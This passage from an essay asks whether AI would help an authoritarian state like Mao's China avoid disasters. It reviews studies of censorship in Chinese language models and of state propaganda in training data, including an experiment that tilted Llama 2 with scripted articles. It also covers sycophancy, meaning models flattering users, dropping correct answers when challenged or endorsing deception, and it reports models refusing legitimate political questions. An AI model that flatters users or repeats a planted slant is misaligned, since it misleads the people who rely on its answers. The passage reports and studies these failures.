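Yang's experiment measured how well a machine censors, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a ruler understands his country. Foreign data also offers a partial way out of the dilemma, although Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, doubts that better algorithms, faster computers or more data can solve it. Chinese speakers on Twitter are mostly emigrants and people who know how to get round the internet controls, so their posts would contain little information about a district as isolated as Xinyang was in 1959.

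The essay's argument is much stronger for speech than for physical facts. Repression doesn't change how a wheat field looks in a satellite image or how much a grain truck weighs. An autocrat could therefore be well informed about crops, traffic and electricity but badly informed about whether people believe him, whether officials are obeying or how hard a foreign army would fight. Farrell and colleagues cite Vladimir Putin's misjudgement of Ukrainian morale in 2022. China's remaining danger lies more in war and epidemics than in its harvest, so these instruments would work best on the smaller risk.

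### Censorship inside Chinese language models

Chinese leaders and officials have been able to ask language models questions since 2023, but the law restricts what those models may answer. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. Between April and July 2025, the regulator ran a campaign that made companies change their models and tighten their filters.

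In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in about 100 separate conversations. Some questions were about events censored on Chinese social media, and others came from human rights reports or from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked.

| Model, asked in Chinese | Developed in | Share of questions refused |
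| --- | --- | --- |
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five American models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Pan and Xu also counted answers that failed to give the main facts, and DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22 per cent. The American models had rates between 6 and 10 per cent, and some Chinese models did no worse. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

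The Chinese models refused far fewer of the 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability can't explain the pattern. Asking in English made some difference, but much less than the model's country of origin did. ChatGLM, which refused the fewest questions of the four, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals, and ChatGLM's university origins may also explain its behaviour.

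A newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tests more directly what the companies restrict. It gave ten models requests that differed only in whether the activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused much more often when the setting was China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

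That matches what researchers had found about Chinese social media, where censors removed calls to gather but left up much harsh criticism, perhaps because Beijing could learn from complaints where local officials were failing. But the Chinese models also refused some criticism that included no call to gather. Liu and colleagues suggest that a company risks punishment for allowing too much and loses little by blocking too much, so it has no reason to preserve complaints that the state might find useful. They call the result "a boundary without the machinery that once calibrated it". This change increases the risk of disaster, because Beijing needed to hear complaints like a villager's objection to a quota in 1959.

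An example from public health is closer to a real emergency. According to the medical article *DeepSeek for healthcare*, when someone asked DeepSeek about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, it recommended focusing on "positive achievements and continuous improvements".

China's leaders need not use the public versions, however. Xinhua has long written confidential bulletins for senior officials containing news it doesn't publish, and a company could similarly supply the Politburo with a model that has no filters. That would deal with refusals, but the model would still have the slant it picked up from the text it learned from.

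Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced that slant through six studies in *State media control influences large language models*. They compared a large public collection of Chinese web pages, of the kind companies use for training, with some 700,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.64 per cent of the pages shared long passages with those articles. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, because others had copied the wording elsewhere.

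They then trained an open American model, Llama 2, on additional scripted articles. After only 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80 per cent of the time. Commercial models showed a similar tilt. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they were split about evenly.

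Waight and colleagues admit that they can't see how companies train their commercial models and that none of the studies is conclusive on its own. But the pattern has persisted in newer models than those they began with. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, in which the less open a country's media were, the more the answers in its language favoured those in power. A Chinese leader who asked an unfiltered American model in Chinese about his own record would therefore get back some of what his propaganda officials had written.

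### Flattery

Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including one on medical and mathematical questions. Like the size of a harvest, the answers were matters of fact. The models were sycophantic in 58.2 per cent of cases, and in 14.7 per cent they changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

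People seem to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments, 1,604 participants discussed personal quarrels with an AI, and flattering answers increased their trust in it. Companies adjust their models partly according to users' ratings, so this preference for agreement influences how the models behave.

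The participants were ordinary people with everyday quarrels, and nobody has run such an experiment on a dictator. A model could be a better adviser than a frightened official, because it has no career or family to protect. A ruler could ask it to make the best case against his policy, or consult several models and compare them. But a ruler who wants objections can already get them from people, as Mao could have done by asking his colleagues for the best case against the communes, and a ruler who doesn't want them will prefer a model that agrees with him. If all seven members of the Standing Committee consult that same model, their separate judgements are also worth less, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

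### Replaying 1959 with AI

Suppose that Mao's government had possessed today's sensors and language models, with the same leaders and the same politics.

AI would have helped a great deal in checking harvest reports. The leaders already doubted some of the record yields but had no independent figures to replace them. Satellite images would have exposed the false claims within weeks, provided Beijing controlled the data. A province that ran its own system could have altered the results, as cities later did with their air-quality readings.

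Once the government knew the size of the harvest, it could have adjusted the quotas with simple arithmetic. The state collected 52 million tonnes in 1958, about 26 per cent of the crop. The same share of the smaller 1959 crop, about 170 million tonnes, would have been 44 million, but the state took 64 million. The extra 20 million tonnes would have fed 100 million people for a year at 200 kg each. Beijing had cut Hubei's deliveries after the floods of 1954 without computers. Software would have made such adjustments faster and fairer between counties, but someone would still have had to allow them.

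**The warning at Lushan.** Better information would have mattered less by the time of the Lushan meeting in July 1959. In April, Mao had read figures showing that about 25 million people in 15 provinces were short of food, and he had the figures sent urgently to the provincial leaders. But he treated the shortage as temporary, and knowing about it did not make him more willing to listen to Peng Dehuai at the meeting.

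An AI system could have issued the same warning, but Mao could have had the system altered, replaced or restricted to his own office. It would have had the best chance of changing the outcome by showing everyone at Lushan the same trustworthy harvest figure. Peng's colleagues could dismiss his letter as one man's opinion, but they would have found it harder to dismiss a figure that each of them had seen and knew the others had seen. Even so, they had already given way to Mao once against their better judgement, and a leader who controls the system also controls who sees the figure.

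Most of the deaths came after the Lushan conference, when Mao pressed on with the Leap. If he changed course once he understood the scale of the famine, as Fan and colleagues believe, daily death figures from every county could have saved most of those people. If he put industry ahead of peasants' lives, the figures would have made much less difference. The end of zero-COVID suggests that good figures may not be enough, because the leadership had a published forecast of the deaths for six months and did little to prevent them.

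AI would have corrected the harvest report and made a sensible quota easy to calculate, and it might have shortened the famine by many months, but it would not have given anyone the power to overrule Mao.

### Better tools for a bad aim

In the Cultural Revolution, Mao's aim was the problem, but better information could still have prevented some of the deaths. For example, enemies of the April 22 faction in Guangxi reported a Taiwanese plot to Beijing. Analysts with access to the faction's messages might have seen that the plot didn't exist.

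Better information would not have helped most of the families in Binyang, because the Party's records correctly showed whose parents had been landlords. More complete records would have produced longer lists of targets. A modern system could compile such lists for the whole country in an afternoon and include people whose only offence was a private message or a friendship with someone already listed.

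The overall effect of AI thus depends on how much of the remaining danger comes from error and how much from intent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI removes 70 per cent of the risk of disasters caused by error and raises the risk of deliberate ones by half. If s is the share of today's risk that comes from error, the new risk as a fraction of the old one is

0.3 × s + 1.5 × (1 − s)

| Share of today's risk that comes from error | Change in total risk |
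| --- | --- |
| 80% | Falls by 46% |
| 50% | Falls by 10% |
| 20% | Rises by 26% |

A reader who sees the Great Leap Forward as the typical Party disaster belongs in the top row of the table and should welcome AI, while one who sees the Cultural Revolution as typical belongs in the bottom row. China's food markets have already removed much of the danger of a famine caused by error, which is a reason to choose a lower row. The risks of pandemics and miscalculated wars are reasons to choose a higher one.

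The line between error and intent is also less firm than the table implies. Mao's aim in 1958, to make China rich and strong, was harmless in itself, but he was willing to let other people suffer almost any harm to achieve it. An AI that faithfully pursued the steel target would have served that aim very well. Avoiding the famine required a planner that also gave weight to peasants' lives, and Mao would have decided whether the AI did.

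### Speed and scale

An order in 1958 had to pass through provinces, counties and communes, and people along the way delayed, misunderstood or softened it. An AI-run state could apply a new rule to every household on the same day. Simple software has already applied a mistaken rule on a large scale. From 2016 an Australian government program, later known as Robodebt, estimated welfare recipients' incomes by averaging their annual pay, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and the program raised that to about 20,000 a week. It wrongly demanded money from more than 400,000 people. The program ran until 2019, even though lawyers and officials had warned that it was unlawful and Australia is a democracy with courts and a free press.

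Automated controls can also silence the people who would report a mistake. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou changed the COVID-19 health codes of 1,317 people to red, which barred them from travelling, because they had planned to protest about frozen bank deposits. In Xinyang in 1959, local leaders needed militia on the roads to keep hungry people from leaving. The Zhengzhou case became a national scandal, and the city punished five officials.

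Uniform execution would remove another source of correction, the differences between how provinces carry out policy. If every province had followed the policy of the Leap as closely as Anhui, far more people would have died, and there would have been no less badly hit neighbour, such as Jiangsu, to compare Anhui with. The household contracts that ended the danger of famine also began as local departures from national policy, and a system that reported every departure and stopped it at once would have stopped them too.

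Faster administration would help just as much in reversing a policy. After Mao accepted there was a famine, it took months to reopen kitchens, release grain and buy food abroad, and software could have arranged much of that in days. But a government must first decide to reverse course, and starving people die within weeks or months. If the state can carry out orders faster, someone has to be able to tell the leader sooner that an order is wrong.
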